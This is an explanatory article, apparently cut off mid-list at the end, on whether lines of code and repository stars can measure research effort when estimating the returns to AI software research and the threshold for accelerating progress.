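# Lines of code and repository stars as measures of research effort in AI progress

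## What are research effort and research output, and why count code or stars?

Analysts of AI progress count lines of code and repository stars as substitutes for the hours that go into research, which few people record. Those hours matter for predicting whether AI progress will speed up or slow down. Companies already use AI systems to help build the next ones. If AI takes over most of that work, each improvement could speed up the next, or the remaining problems could get harder faster than the AI gets better, and progress would slow. To judge which is more likely, an analyst wants to know how much improvement each unit of research has produced so far, which requires records of both the work done and its results.

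Most data on research effort at the leading AI companies is not public. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) listed the data they would need and compared it with what is available. Outside estimates suggest that total staff at these companies is growing two- to threefold a year, but that count includes salespeople and lawyers, and they would need a breakdown by seniority and role. They found no data on how much computing power the companies use to run AI models as research assistants. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), who both worked on that paper, acknowledge that companies released many useful figures in the first half of 2026, but still name the shortage of data as one of the paper's main points.

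Public software projects, by contrast, keep their code and the history of every accepted change in a public repository. The website GitHub hosts many of these repositories and shows who changed which lines on which day, and how many users have bookmarked each project. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pointed out in April that a long public history of contributions gives a rough sense of the human effort behind a result. Its example was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time on fixed hardware.

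Even there, nobody had kept a log of hours. When METR (2026) wanted them in July, it had to interview two contributors and use a language model to guess the rest from the code. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses a similar method on the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. For each accepted change, three AI models estimate how long one experienced engineer would need to reproduce it without AI. Sometimes the only evidence is a single figure from a company. Anthropic reported that its contributors get eight times as much code accepted per day as before AI. In a July 2026 note on METR's site, Thomas Kwa infers from this that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher there achieves.

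### Effort, output and software efficiency

Research effort is the work put into research. The ideal unit is the researcher-hour, adjusted for skill so that an expert's hour counts for more than a beginner's. Some models use a broader measure. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI systems doing research and the chips used for experiments into one quantity. Its growth is the average growth of the three components, weighted by what the company spends on each. Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on staff, whose number grows by 20% a year, and half on experiment chips, whose number grows by 60%. Its research effort by this measure grows by 40% a year. A count of code could at best track the 20% growth in staff. This gap matters in practice because, by one estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and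 only 10% on final training runs.

Research output is what the effort achieves. In this literature it mostly means gains in software efficiency. Software efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance, so if a new training method reaches the old level with half the computation, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If A is set to 1 in 2019, it reaches 700 in 2026, after about nine and a half doublings.

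A cannot be measured directly, so it is less solid than its definition suggests. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) describe two ways to estimate it in machine learning. One fixes a benchmark and a passing score and tracks the resources needed to reach that score. The other fits a statistical model of performance to many systems and estimates a single average efficiency. They find neither fully satisfactory, since an improvement can save much more computation in large systems than in small ones, and can help on one task but not another. In February 2026, Epoch AI raised the further possibility that most of the measured progress comes from better data, and much of the rest from a few changes that help only at large scale. If so, part of the rise in A reflects bigger computers, and dividing all of it by researcher-hours would give researchers too much credit.

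### What a repository records

A line of code is one line of program text, and analysts can count lines in several ways. Suppose a contributor deletes 40 lines from a 300-line program and writes 60 new ones. The program now has 320 lines, with 60 lines added and 100 lines changed if the analyst sums additions and deletions. Merged lines are the ones that a project's maintainers have accepted into the shared codebase. If the same contributor had first written 200 lines for an idea that failed and thrown them away, a count of merged lines would leave them out, even though they took hours to write. Failed ideas are common. The speedrun contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that did not work.

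The counts also differ in which measure of effort they could stand for. A program's total length builds up over the life of a project, so it most naturally corresponds to all the hours worked to date, though imperfectly, since cleaning up code well makes a program shorter. Lines added per month correspond to hours worked per month. An analyst who plots total lines against efficiency and treats total lines as current effort has confused a running total with a rate.

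A star is a public bookmark that a GitHub user gives to a repository. Giving one takes only a click, so any link between stars and research effort is indirect. Using stars to track effort assumes that attention to a project brings in a proportional amount of work, while using them to track output assumes that people bookmark what is useful.

### One count cannot do both jobs

A proxy is a quantity that an analyst counts because nobody recorded the one of interest. Input proxies stand in for effort, and output proxies stand in for results. Economists have long needed both. Erdil and colleagues list research spending and numbers of full-time researchers among the usual input measures, and patents and productivity among the usual output measures. Some studies have used patents as an input proxy, though, and others as an output proxy. Code could also be used as either, because a rise in merged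 lines could mean that people worked more or that they got more done.

A count may be defensible as a measure of either research effort or research output, but one calculation cannot use it for both. Forecasters want to estimate the returns to research, r, which is the percentage rise in software efficiency that goes with a one percent rise in research effort over the long run. With steady growth, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Suppose one project quadruples its research hours while its efficiency doubles, so r is 0.5, and another doubles its hours while its efficiency quadruples, so r is 2. If both codebases triple in length, an analyst who uses length to measure both effort and output will calculate an r of 1 for each project, because the calculation divides the same growth by itself and gives 1 regardless of how hours and efficiency changed.

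### The law of motion

Most of this work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy, and that others have since applied to computer chips, crops and medicine. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

growth rate of A = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is the proportional growth of software efficiency, say 5% a month. E is research effort at that moment.

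The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the growth rate changes when more people work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies it by only about 1.4, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for one another. Economists call this stepping on toes.

The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder progress gets as the easy ideas run out. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort yields. If β is 0, ideas don't get harder to find.

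The constant θ (theta) sets the overall speed of growth, and its value depends on the units of work, such as hours or years. It does not affect whether growth speeds up or slows down.

(Notation varies. Erdil and colleagues write I for effort, while Cunningham and colleagues write R and keep E for the chips used in experiments.)

The returns to research are the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. To see why this matches the description in words, suppose that effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. E^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, and A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of efficiency. For the two to cancel, λ times the growth of effort must equal β times the growth of efficiency, which rearranges to

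r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E)

If effort grows by 10% a year and efficiency by 5%, r is 0.5. Erdil and colleagues call this division the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates, because it can mislead when growth is uneven and λ is small. They also show that when effort and efficiency both rise smoothly, the data can be enough to estimate r precisely but leave λ and β almost unknown. In the American economy from 1948 to 2014, effort and efficiency move together so closely that 67 yearly observations give about as much information about the separate exponents as three would.

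Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines r slightly differently, as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. If effort grows exponentially at a steady rate, its running total grows at the same rate, so both definitions give the same number. They can give different numbers when the history is short or growth is uneven.

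### Why r = 1 is the threshold

Suppose that AI does all of the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Three steps then lead to the threshold.

1. Research effort now consists of AI labour. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research, so effort is proportional to efficiency: E = c · A, where c stands for the fixed stock of chips.
2. Put c · A in place of E in the law of motion. The growth rate of A becomes θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β).
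3. The only thing on the right that still changes is A. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. If λ is smaller than β, each gain lowers it. If they are equal, growth carries on at a constant rate.

If β is positive, λ exceeds β exactly when r exceeds 1. Forethought calls the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion and the slowing case a fizzle, and illustrates both with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers, and four after the next doubling. Each doubling takes more papers than the last, and how many more determines whether progress accelerates or slows.

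| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed (fizzle) | Months (fizzle) | Papers needed (explosion) | Months (explosion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the fizzle, the number of papers needed triples with each doubling while the workforce only doubles, so r is about 0.63. In the explosion, the number needed rises by half each time, so r is about 1.7. Ideas get harder to find in both columns. The waiting times in the explosion add up to only eight months, even over infinitely many doublings. That is impossible in practice, and Forethought expects r to fall towards zero as software nears its physical limits.

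The threshold relies on step 1. AI labour grows in proportion to A only if A measures how efficiently AI systems run, but much of the available data measures how efficiently they train. Epoch AI makes this point about its own case studies. It also warns that the model leaves out experiments, and so overstates the case for an explosion if research needs a certain amount of computation to test ideas and better software does little to reduce it.

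Cunningham and colleagues handle this with a more general condition. They multiply r by how much AI capability rises with software efficiency and by how much research effort rises with AI capability, and ask whether the product exceeds 1. If a 1% gain in efficiency brings a 1% gain in effort, the two extra terms multiply to 1, so r only has to be above 1. If the gain in effort is only 0.5%, because experiments still have to wait for chips, r must be above 2. Any of these terms can change over time, so an acceleration could start and then die out.

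### What a valid proxy has to do

Published estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1, so a moderate error in measuring the growth of effort can turn a forecast of slowing progress into one of runaway progress. But r depends on effort only through its growth, so a proxy is valid for estimating r if it grows at the same rate as effort, whatever its absolute level.

If a team's work rises from 1,000 hours a month to 2,000, and each hour produces ten lines of code, the count rises from 10,000 lines to 20,000. It correctly shows one doubling, and would do so even if each hour produced a thousand lines. In the law of motion, θ absorbs the number of lines per hour. A method that misses a third of all hours also measures growth correctly, provided it misses a third every year. The measure becomes inaccurate when the number of lines per hour changes, which is called proxy drift. If the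 team had gone from ten lines an hour to twenty over the same period, the count would have quadrupled, and the estimate of r would be half its true value.

Hours can also overstate the growth of research effort, because a field that expands quickly may take on less experienced people, and skill-adjusted effort then grows more slowly than hours.

A proxy for research effort must grow in proportion to effort, not just rise with it. If the length of a program grew with the square root of the hours spent on it, four times the hours would produce only twice the code. Code and hours would be perfectly correlated on a logarithmic graph, but the growth rate estimated from lines of code would be half the true rate.

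Measuring research effort also requires deciding whose effort to count. Erdil and colleagues give the example of computer chess, where one can count the people working on the leading chess programs, or everyone in the world who researches game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow group often grows far faster, because it starts from almost nothing, so the narrow count gives a lower r. A single repository is about as narrow as a measure can get, since it leaves out the papers from which contributors took their ideas. A field can also be too broad to measure. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their 2020 study of research productivity, but gave up because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed and they could not assemble a data series for the research behind them.

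One way to choose a measure of research effort is to test which one best predicts progress. Erdil and colleagues ran a minimal version of this test on the American economy, checking whether the number of researchers explains productivity growth better than assuming that research effort has no effect. The improvement was not statistically significant, and they report that input measures often fail this test. The case for a proxy therefore rests mainly on outside evidence, such as projects where both the count of lines or stars and the hours worked are known.

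## How does an error in measuring effort change the estimated returns to research?

Analysts estimate r either by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, or by plotting efficiency against all the effort to date and measuring the slope. Some errors in the effort data cancel out in both calculations, but others can move an estimate across the r = 1 threshold.

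### Two ways to estimate r

The division needs logarithmic growth rates, because dividing percentages gives the wrong r when growth is fast. The value of r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. If efficiency triples in a year while effort doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2 = 1.58, where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing the percentage growth rates, 200 and 100, would give 2.

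A small error in measuring effort can move the estimated returns from above 1 to below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates of how fast AI algorithms are becoming more efficient to get 0.92 a year in logarithms, or a 2.5-fold gain. It also cites growth of 0.85 a year in OpenAI's staff, or 2.3-fold. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1.08. If the staff had grown 2.6-fold, the result would have been 0.96. Growth in research inputs is the denominator of both returns ratios the paper uses, so an error in measuring it affects both.

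The second method comes from solving the law of motion. The solution is simplest when λ is 1.

1. With λ = 1, the law of motion is (1/A) · dA/dt = θ · E · A^(−β).
2. Multiply both sides by A^β. The right side becomes θ · E, and the left side becomes A^(β−1) · dA/dt, which is the rate of change of A^β / β.
3. Add up both sides from the start of the project, when efficiency was A₀. This gives (A^β − A₀^β) / β = θ · C, where C is the total effort since the start.
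4. Once efficiency has risen far above its starting level, A₀^β is negligible and A^β ≈ β · θ · C. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives ln A ≈ (1/β) · ln C + constant.

A graph of ln A against ln C is therefore close to a straight line with slope 1/β, which equals r when λ is 1. With only two measurements, the slope is ln(A₂/A₁) / ln(C₂/C₁).

When λ is not 1, the general solution that Erdil and colleagues derive adds up E^λ instead of E. The slope still equals r if effort grows exponentially, but if effort stays constant, the slope is 1/β, which is 1/λ times r. With λ at 0.5, an analyst would report twice the true r even with a perfect record of hours. The division method can also fail. For the chess program Stockfish, it gives almost three times the value that Erdil and colleagues get by fitting the whole law of motion.

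### Constant factors, unequal growth and drift

A constant factor, such as 50 lines of code per hour, cancels out of both calculations. On a logarithmic graph, it shifts every point the same distance to the right and leaves the slope unchanged.

METR multiplied its running total of hours for the NanoGPT speedrun by a constant factor because its language model's estimates were lower than the hours contributors remembered. The 95% confidence interval for that factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62. The value of r would be the same at either end, but METR's main measure, the number of hours behind each 1% improvement, rises in proportion to the factor. The factor cancels out of r only if the model underestimated early and late work to the same degree.

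A proxy may also grow at a different rate from effort. If the count P is proportional to effort raised to some power γ (gamma), then ln P grows γ times as fast as ln E, and

estimated r = r / γ

If program length grows with the square root of the hours worked, γ is 0.5, and a true r of 0.8 is estimated as 1.6, which is above the threshold instead of below it.

When γ is above 1, the estimate is too low, which can happen when effort is measured by research spending. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a field that already absorbs substantial resources, doubling the budget may not buy twice the research, because the extra demand raises prices. If spending has to rise 2.5-fold to double the research, γ is 1.32, and a true r of 1.2 is estimated as 0.91. Economists can correct for this by dividing spending by researchers' wages, but the correction may be incomplete if the last researcher hired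 is less productive than the average one.

Proxy drift adds a term to the denominator:

estimated r = (growth of A) / (growth of E + growth of lines per hour)

If efficiency triples every year and hours double, the true r is 1.58. But if code also becomes wordier, so that lines per hour double each year, the number of lines written per year quadruples and the estimate is ln 3 / ln 4 = 0.79, which is below the threshold of 1. The estimate falls below 1 whenever lines per hour grow by more than 50% a year, because the number of lines written then grows faster than efficiency. If lines per hour instead fell by a quarter each year, perhaps because contributors wrote tighter code, the number of lines written would grow only 1.5-fold a year and the estimate would rise to 2.71.

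A longer record reduces the error from a one-off change in lines per hour, but not from a steady drift. Suppose lines per hour double once, when a team adopts a new tool, and then stay constant. Over five years, efficiency rises 243-fold, hours 32-fold and lines 64-fold. The estimate is then 1.32, much closer to the true value than the 0.79 from a single year. If lines per hour double every year, the estimate remains 0.79 however long the record is.

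Errors of this size would change the conclusions of published work. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures effort in three fields of AI by the number of papers, and its central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half if returns stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else held progress back. If the logarithm of the number of papers had grown twice as fast as the logarithm of actual effort, the true values of r would be about twice as high. If it had grown half as fast, the true values would be about 0.6 to 0.95, and progress would slow down.

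Economists can remove drift when they know its size. Cunningham and colleagues show how to do this for research spending by subtracting the growth in the prices of research inputs from the growth in spending, which leaves the growth in effort. But they know of no ready-made price index that suits AI research, where computing gets cheaper quickly and wages do not. Correcting lines of code in the same way would require a record of how the number of lines written per hour changed over the years. Patents have a similar problem. Erdil and colleagues note that a change in intellectual property law can alter what a patent represents without any change in the research behind it.

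### Work that the count leaves out

The approximation in step 4 above ignores the work behind the project's starting point. To put it back, let U be the effort that would have been needed to reach the starting efficiency under the same law of motion. The equation then becomes A^β = β · θ · (C + U), and the correct slope between two measurements is

r = ln(A₂/A₁) / ln((C₂ + U) / (C₁ + U))

Suppose counted hours rise from 100 to 400 while efficiency doubles. The counted hours alone give an r of 0.5. If 200 hours of earlier work went uncounted, total effort rose from 300 to 600 and r is 1. If 1,000 hours went uncounted, total effort rose from 1,100 to 1,400 and r is 2.9. The same progress can therefore imply a slowdown or a rapid acceleration, depending on how much earlier work the analyst counts.

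The error is largest when a project is young. At any moment, the slope against counted effort is r × C / (C + U), where r is the true slope, C is counted work and U is earlier, uncounted work. The slope starts near zero, reaches half of r when C equals U, and approaches r only when C far exceeds U. An analyst could mistake this rise for improving returns.

This formula treats U as fixed, but U can grow as a project takes in outside work. In the same example, suppose U rises from 200 hours to 1,100 because contributors adopt techniques that others spent 900 hours developing. Total effort then rises from 300 hours to 1,500, and r is 0.43, slightly below the uncorrected 0.5. METR's language-model estimates suggest that an original change in the speedrun took about eight times as many hours per 1% gain as one imported from elsewhere.

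The division method does not need a record of earlier work, but leaving out current work can still bias its estimate of r. Whether an omission raises or lowers r depends on how fast the missing part grew. Ho and Whitfill note that residual connections, a design feature of many language models, owe much to research on computer vision. A count of papers on language processing leaves out that research. Measures based only on AI companies leave out universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the measured growth of effort and so raise r. But Ho and Whitfill also mention that outside ideas may be much less useful to the leading companies, because it isn't clear they will work at the scale of the largest models.

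Leaving out an input that grew faster instead raises the estimated r. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 log units a year and its spending on computing by 1.3, while efficiency grew by 1.1. Measuring effort by staff alone would give an r of 1.29. If computing gets two-thirds of the weight, in line with their estimate of its share of research spending, combined effort grew by about 1.15 and r is 0.96. A count of code could therefore overstate r even if it matched researcher-hours exactly.

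### Why a flattening curve can mislead

The slope equals r only if both axes are logarithmic. A plot of the logarithm of efficiency against unlogged effort flattens for any positive r. The table compares two projects that follow exact power laws, one with an r of 0.5 and one with an r of 2. Both have an efficiency of 1 at 100 hours.

| Total hours | Efficiency, r = 0.5 | Rise in ln A | Efficiency, r = 2 | Rise in ln A |
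|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 200 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 300 | 1.73 | 0.20 | 9 | 0.81 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.14 | 16 | 0.58 |

In both projects, each further 100 hours adds less to ln A than the last. The rises are four times as large in the project where r is 2, but they shrink in the same proportion, so the two curves look identical once the vertical axis is rescaled. A flattening curve on these axes therefore shows that a given percentage gain takes more hours than it did before, but not that r is below 1.

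The curve is straight only if β is 0, which means that each 1% gain takes the same number of hours. METR found this to be roughly true in the speedrun as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Efficiency doubled while the estimated hours needed for a 1% gain barely changed, so 2^β is about 1 and β is about 0. Taken literally, r = λ/β would then be enormous. METR doubts that the hours per 1% gain would stay constant over a wider range, and treats the straight line as a local approximation to what is probably a power law.

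Comparing the effort needed for a 1% gain at two levels of efficiency avoids a problem with cumulative totals, because work done before the first measurement doesn't affect the result. But a measurement error that changes over time can still bias the comparison. If later records required more failed experiments that left no trace in the code, the true effort needed for a 1% gain could have doubled while the estimates stayed flat. In that case β would be 1 and, if λ is 1, r would also be 1. METR itself calls the evidence that this effort stayed constant very weak, because it is hard to judge from code how long someone worked.

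### Random error and the choice of measure

Random mistakes in measuring effort do not simply average out when an analyst fits a line through many points. They spread the points out horizontally without any matching change in efficiency, which makes the fitted line too flat. If V is the variance of true log effort across the data and N is the variance of the error, then on average

estimated r = r · V / (V + N)

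With V at 1 and N at 0.25, a true r of 1.2 would be estimated as 0.96. If the data covered a wider range of effort, so that V was 4, the estimate would be 1.13. The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to true effort or efficiency. Random error in the efficiency data makes the slope less precise but does not bias it. An analyst can therefore predict log effort from log efficiency instead and take the inverse of the slope. If both series contain only random error of this kind, the true r lies between the two results on average.

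Errors in the input measure can also hide whether effort matters at all. Erdil and colleagues warn that a poor proxy, such as a patent count distorted by changes in the law, would produce a very low estimate of λ. They argue that nobody should use an input measure for predictions until a model that includes it explains progress better than a model with λ set to 0, in which effort has no effect.

The number of American researchers fails that test as a predictor of productivity, with a p-value of 0.13. If researchers had no effect, an improvement in fit at least this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ came out negative in six of them, which would mean that more research slows progress. They conclude that the data alone give little reason to believe this measure of research drives productivity,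 so anyone who believes it needs other grounds. They do not conclude that research is useless. They think their result strengthens an earlier criticism by Alexey Guzey and colleagues, who argued that Bloom's finding that ideas are getting harder to find depends on how one measures research.

The chess data give stronger results, with a p-value of 0.004. Volunteers have improved the chess engine Stockfish in public for years, and they test proposed changes on a shared platform called Fishtest. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed per day, a proxy that comes from the project's own records, much like a count of code. They also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, and it predicted the rest slightly better than a model that ignored effort.

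They still describe the evidence as weak, because effort may respond to progress as well as cause it. If a line of research gets more tests when it looks promising, the estimated effect of effort could be too high or too low. The usual remedy is to find something that changes the amount of effort but does not otherwise influence progress, and they found nothing suitable. A count of code has the same weakness, because a breakthrough can attract new contributors, whose code is then partly a result of the progress it is supposed to explain.

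## How well do lines of code track hours worked and software delivered?

Software managers have used program length to estimate work for decades. The best-known method is the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which the American engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 in his book *Software Engineering Economics*. He fitted curves to the records of 63 finished projects. For the simplest type, in which a small team writes a familiar kind of program, the equation is

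person-months = 2.4 · KLOC^1.05

For the hardest type, such as software that has to run within tight hardware limits, it is

person-months = 3.6 · KLOC^1.20

KLOC is the number of delivered lines in thousands. A person-month is 152 hours of work, including design, testing and management.

By the first equation, a simple program of 10,000 lines takes 2.4 × 10^1.05 = 26.9 person-months, or about 4,100 hours. That is about two and a half lines an hour, because most of the time is spent on work other than typing. A simple program of 20,000 lines takes 55.8 person-months, slightly more than twice as long. A program of the hardest type takes 57 person-months for 10,000 lines and 131 for 20,000.

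Solving the equations for length gives γ, the exponent that relates growth in lines to growth in effort. It is 1/1.05 = 0.95 for simple projects and 1/1.20 = 0.83 for the hardest ones. Lines therefore grow a little more slowly than hours, and using them to measure effort overestimates r by 5% to 20%. A true r of 0.9 would come out as 0.95 for simple projects and 1.08 for the hardest, so even this small difference in growth can move an estimate past the threshold of 1.

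Individual projects vary widely around the curves. Even for the 63 projects that Boehm used to build the basic model, its estimates were within a factor of two of the actual effort only 60% of the time. In 1987 Chris Kemerer tested COCOMO on 15 business projects that had not been used to build it. The estimates were off by about 600% on average, mostly because they were far too high.

Much of that 600% would not affect an estimate of r. If every project at a company takes a seventh of the predicted effort, the factor of seven cancels out. The scatter that remains after correcting for this factor would affect the estimate. Kemerer found that the basic model's estimates explained about two-thirds of the variation in actual effort. If the same were true of the logarithms, random error would reduce the fitted slope by about a third, and a true r of 1.2 would be estimated as 0.8.

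Boehm and Kemerer also compared finished projects with one another, whereas estimates of r usually use data from one project or field over time. A large program may take about twice as many hours as a program half its size, but that doesn't mean the next thousand lines of an existing program will take as long as the previous thousand.

Boehm didn't count comments, software that a project had taken unmodified from elsewhere, or test programs that the team didn't deliver to the customer. A raw count from a GitHub repository includes all of these.

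### Where lines and hours come apart

The number of lines a task needs depends on the programming language. In 2000 Lutz Prechelt compared 80 programs that different people had written to the same specification in seven languages. Programs in scripting languages such as Perl and Python were typically half as long as those in C, C++ or Java, and took no more than half as long to write. Lines per hour were therefore about the same or higher in the scripting languages. If a team switches from C++ to Python, its line count may still track its hours reasonably well, but the same number of lines will represent about twice as much software.

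Style can change the line count within a single language. Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing the work of engineering teams, looked at code that developers wrote with AI help. Its *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* describes this code as more explicit, with more comments and more error handling. Some of that makes a program more robust, and some only makes it longer.

Generated and copied code can account for most of a line count. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Before one group began using an AI autocomplete tool in 2022, its members changed an average of about 42,000 lines a week. In a forty-hour week, that is more than 1,000 lines an hour, far more than anyone could type. The average was about twenty times the median of roughly 2,200 lines. For commits, which are sets of changes that a developer saves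 together, the average was only four times the median. The most likely explanation is that a few people added whole libraries, data files or machine-generated code. Demirer and colleagues limit the effect of such weeks by capping the most extreme 1% of values at each end, but a simple total for a repository counts every line.

Deleting code can be useful work, but a count of net lines treats it as negative. In 1982, managers on Apple's Lisa computer project asked engineers to report how many lines they had written each week. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the graphics software, making it almost six times as fast and about 2,000 lines shorter, so he entered −2,000. His colleague Andy Hertzfeld, who later told the story, recalls that the managers soon stopped asking Atkinson to fill in the form. Adding insertions and deletions together would have given him credit for the work, but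 this method can overstate the effort behind automated edits. A tool can rename a variable on 3,000 lines in seconds, which would count as 6,000 changed lines.

Experiments may leave almost no code behind. Suppose two researchers each work for 100 hours. One writes a 1,000-line program for loading data. The other trains forty small models to find the best learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, then edits one number. Measured by merged lines, the first researcher did a thousand times as much work. If good ideas get rarer and researchers run more failed experiments for each success, lines per hour will fall and the estimate of r will be too high.

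People can also add unnecessary lines to raise the count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that publicly ordered its staff to double their productivity. If a company measures such a target in lines, an engineer can paste the same function into five places instead of writing it once and reusing it. Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun have little reason to do this, because the contest rewards short training times regardless of code length.

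These distortions would cancel out of r if they stayed constant over time, but AI coding tools have quickly changed several of them at once.

### How many more lines for the same task?

The best evidence on how AI changes the amount of code per task comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes how 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

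Kwa later reported line counts for the ten developers who had both tasks that allowed AI and tasks that didn't. When they could use AI, their completed pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines (95% confidence interval). Kwa uses 1.83 as a central estimate but calls it sketchy.

The tasks that allowed AI were chosen at random, so the extra lines probably don't come from those tasks being larger to begin with. Some of the extra lines may not be padding, since developers could have used AI to write tests or small features that they would otherwise have skipped.

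Together, the two results give an estimate of proxy drift. If a task takes 1.19 times as long and produces 1.83 times as many lines, lines per hour rise by a factor of 1.54. The ends of Kwa's interval give factors of 1.03 and 2.16, so lines per hour may have barely changed or may have doubled. The estimate is rough because the 19% slowdown comes from all 16 developers and the line counts come from ten.

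Suppose a field adopts such tools during a two-year record in which efficiency rises ninefold and hours rise fourfold. The true r is ln 9 / ln 4 = 1.58. If people write 1.54 times as many lines per hour by the end, the rate of code writing rises 6.2-fold, and the estimate of r based on lines of code falls to 1.21.

The trial used tools from early 2025, and newer ones may write more or less code for the same task. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the measurement, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. METR considers the new data unreliable for estimating how much AI speeds developers up, but thinks AI likely sped them up more by early 2026 than the year before.

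METR also could not reliably measure how long some developers spent on each task, because they ran several AI agents at once. If someone supervises five agents for an hour, it isn't clear how much of that hour belongs to each one. Even an analyst with a full log of working time would have to choose a rule for dividing it among tasks.

### From lines to releases

METR's trial shows that the same task can take more lines of code. To find out whether people who write more code also deliver more software, Demirer and colleagues tracked developers' public work on GitHub before and after they adopted an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier, which reduces the risk that the comparison group was already using AI without leaving a public trace.

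They distinguish three classes of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, write and edit whole files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and return a pull request. The table gives the change in average weekly activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
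|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – |

A release is a packaged version of a program that its developers publish for others to use. The autonomous agents could not publish releases themselves, so Demirer and colleagues give no release figure for them.

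With interactive agents, developers changed 8.4 times as many lines but published only 1.2 times as many releases. The logarithm of releases grew about 9% as much as the logarithm of lines. If research output grew only as fast as releases, measuring it in lines would overstate its growth, and therefore r, almost twelvefold.

Lines of code would also be a poor measure of human effort over this period. Demirer and colleagues didn't record hours, but a full-time programmer can't work eight times as many hours as before. An occasional contributor could, and the sample includes many of them, so some of the increase in lines may reflect extra work. More of the increase counts as effort if research effort includes the work of AI systems, but we can't convert an agent's lines into researcher-hours from the line count alone.

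The 741% is an average of each developer's own percentage change, which can be much larger than the change in the total. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110. Their average change is 55%, but total commits rise only 11%. Similarly, in this study, commits rose with interactive agents by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. An analyst should therefore not expect the total code in a large repository to rise eightfold when its contributors adopt these tools.

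Developers may also adopt a new tool just when they are about to work harder, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Developers who bought a paid GitHub subscription showed no lasting increase in commits. Those who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, increased their commits by about 23%, though some of that could be a real benefit of Docker. The rise with interactive agents was much larger, at 109%.

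### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage below with human work such as reviewing and testing. How much of a gain gets through depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is near zero, both are needed, and extra code is of little use unless people also do more of the other work. The gain passed to the next stage is

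gain = [θ · G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

G is the factor by which the output of the stage below has risen. In this model, θ (theta) is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when G rises by 1%. It is unrelated to the θ in the law of motion.

They estimated both parameters from the autocomplete data, because autocomplete helps only with the first stage, writing code. The best fit has σ at about 0.25 and θ at about 0.75, so ρ is −3.

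1. Lines rose by 228%, so G is 3.28, and 3.28^(−3) is 0.028.
2. Multiplying by 0.75 and adding 0.25 gives 0.271.
3. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.54, a 54% rise in files. The observed rise was 51%.
4. Using 1.54 as the new G gives the rise in commits, and so on up to releases.

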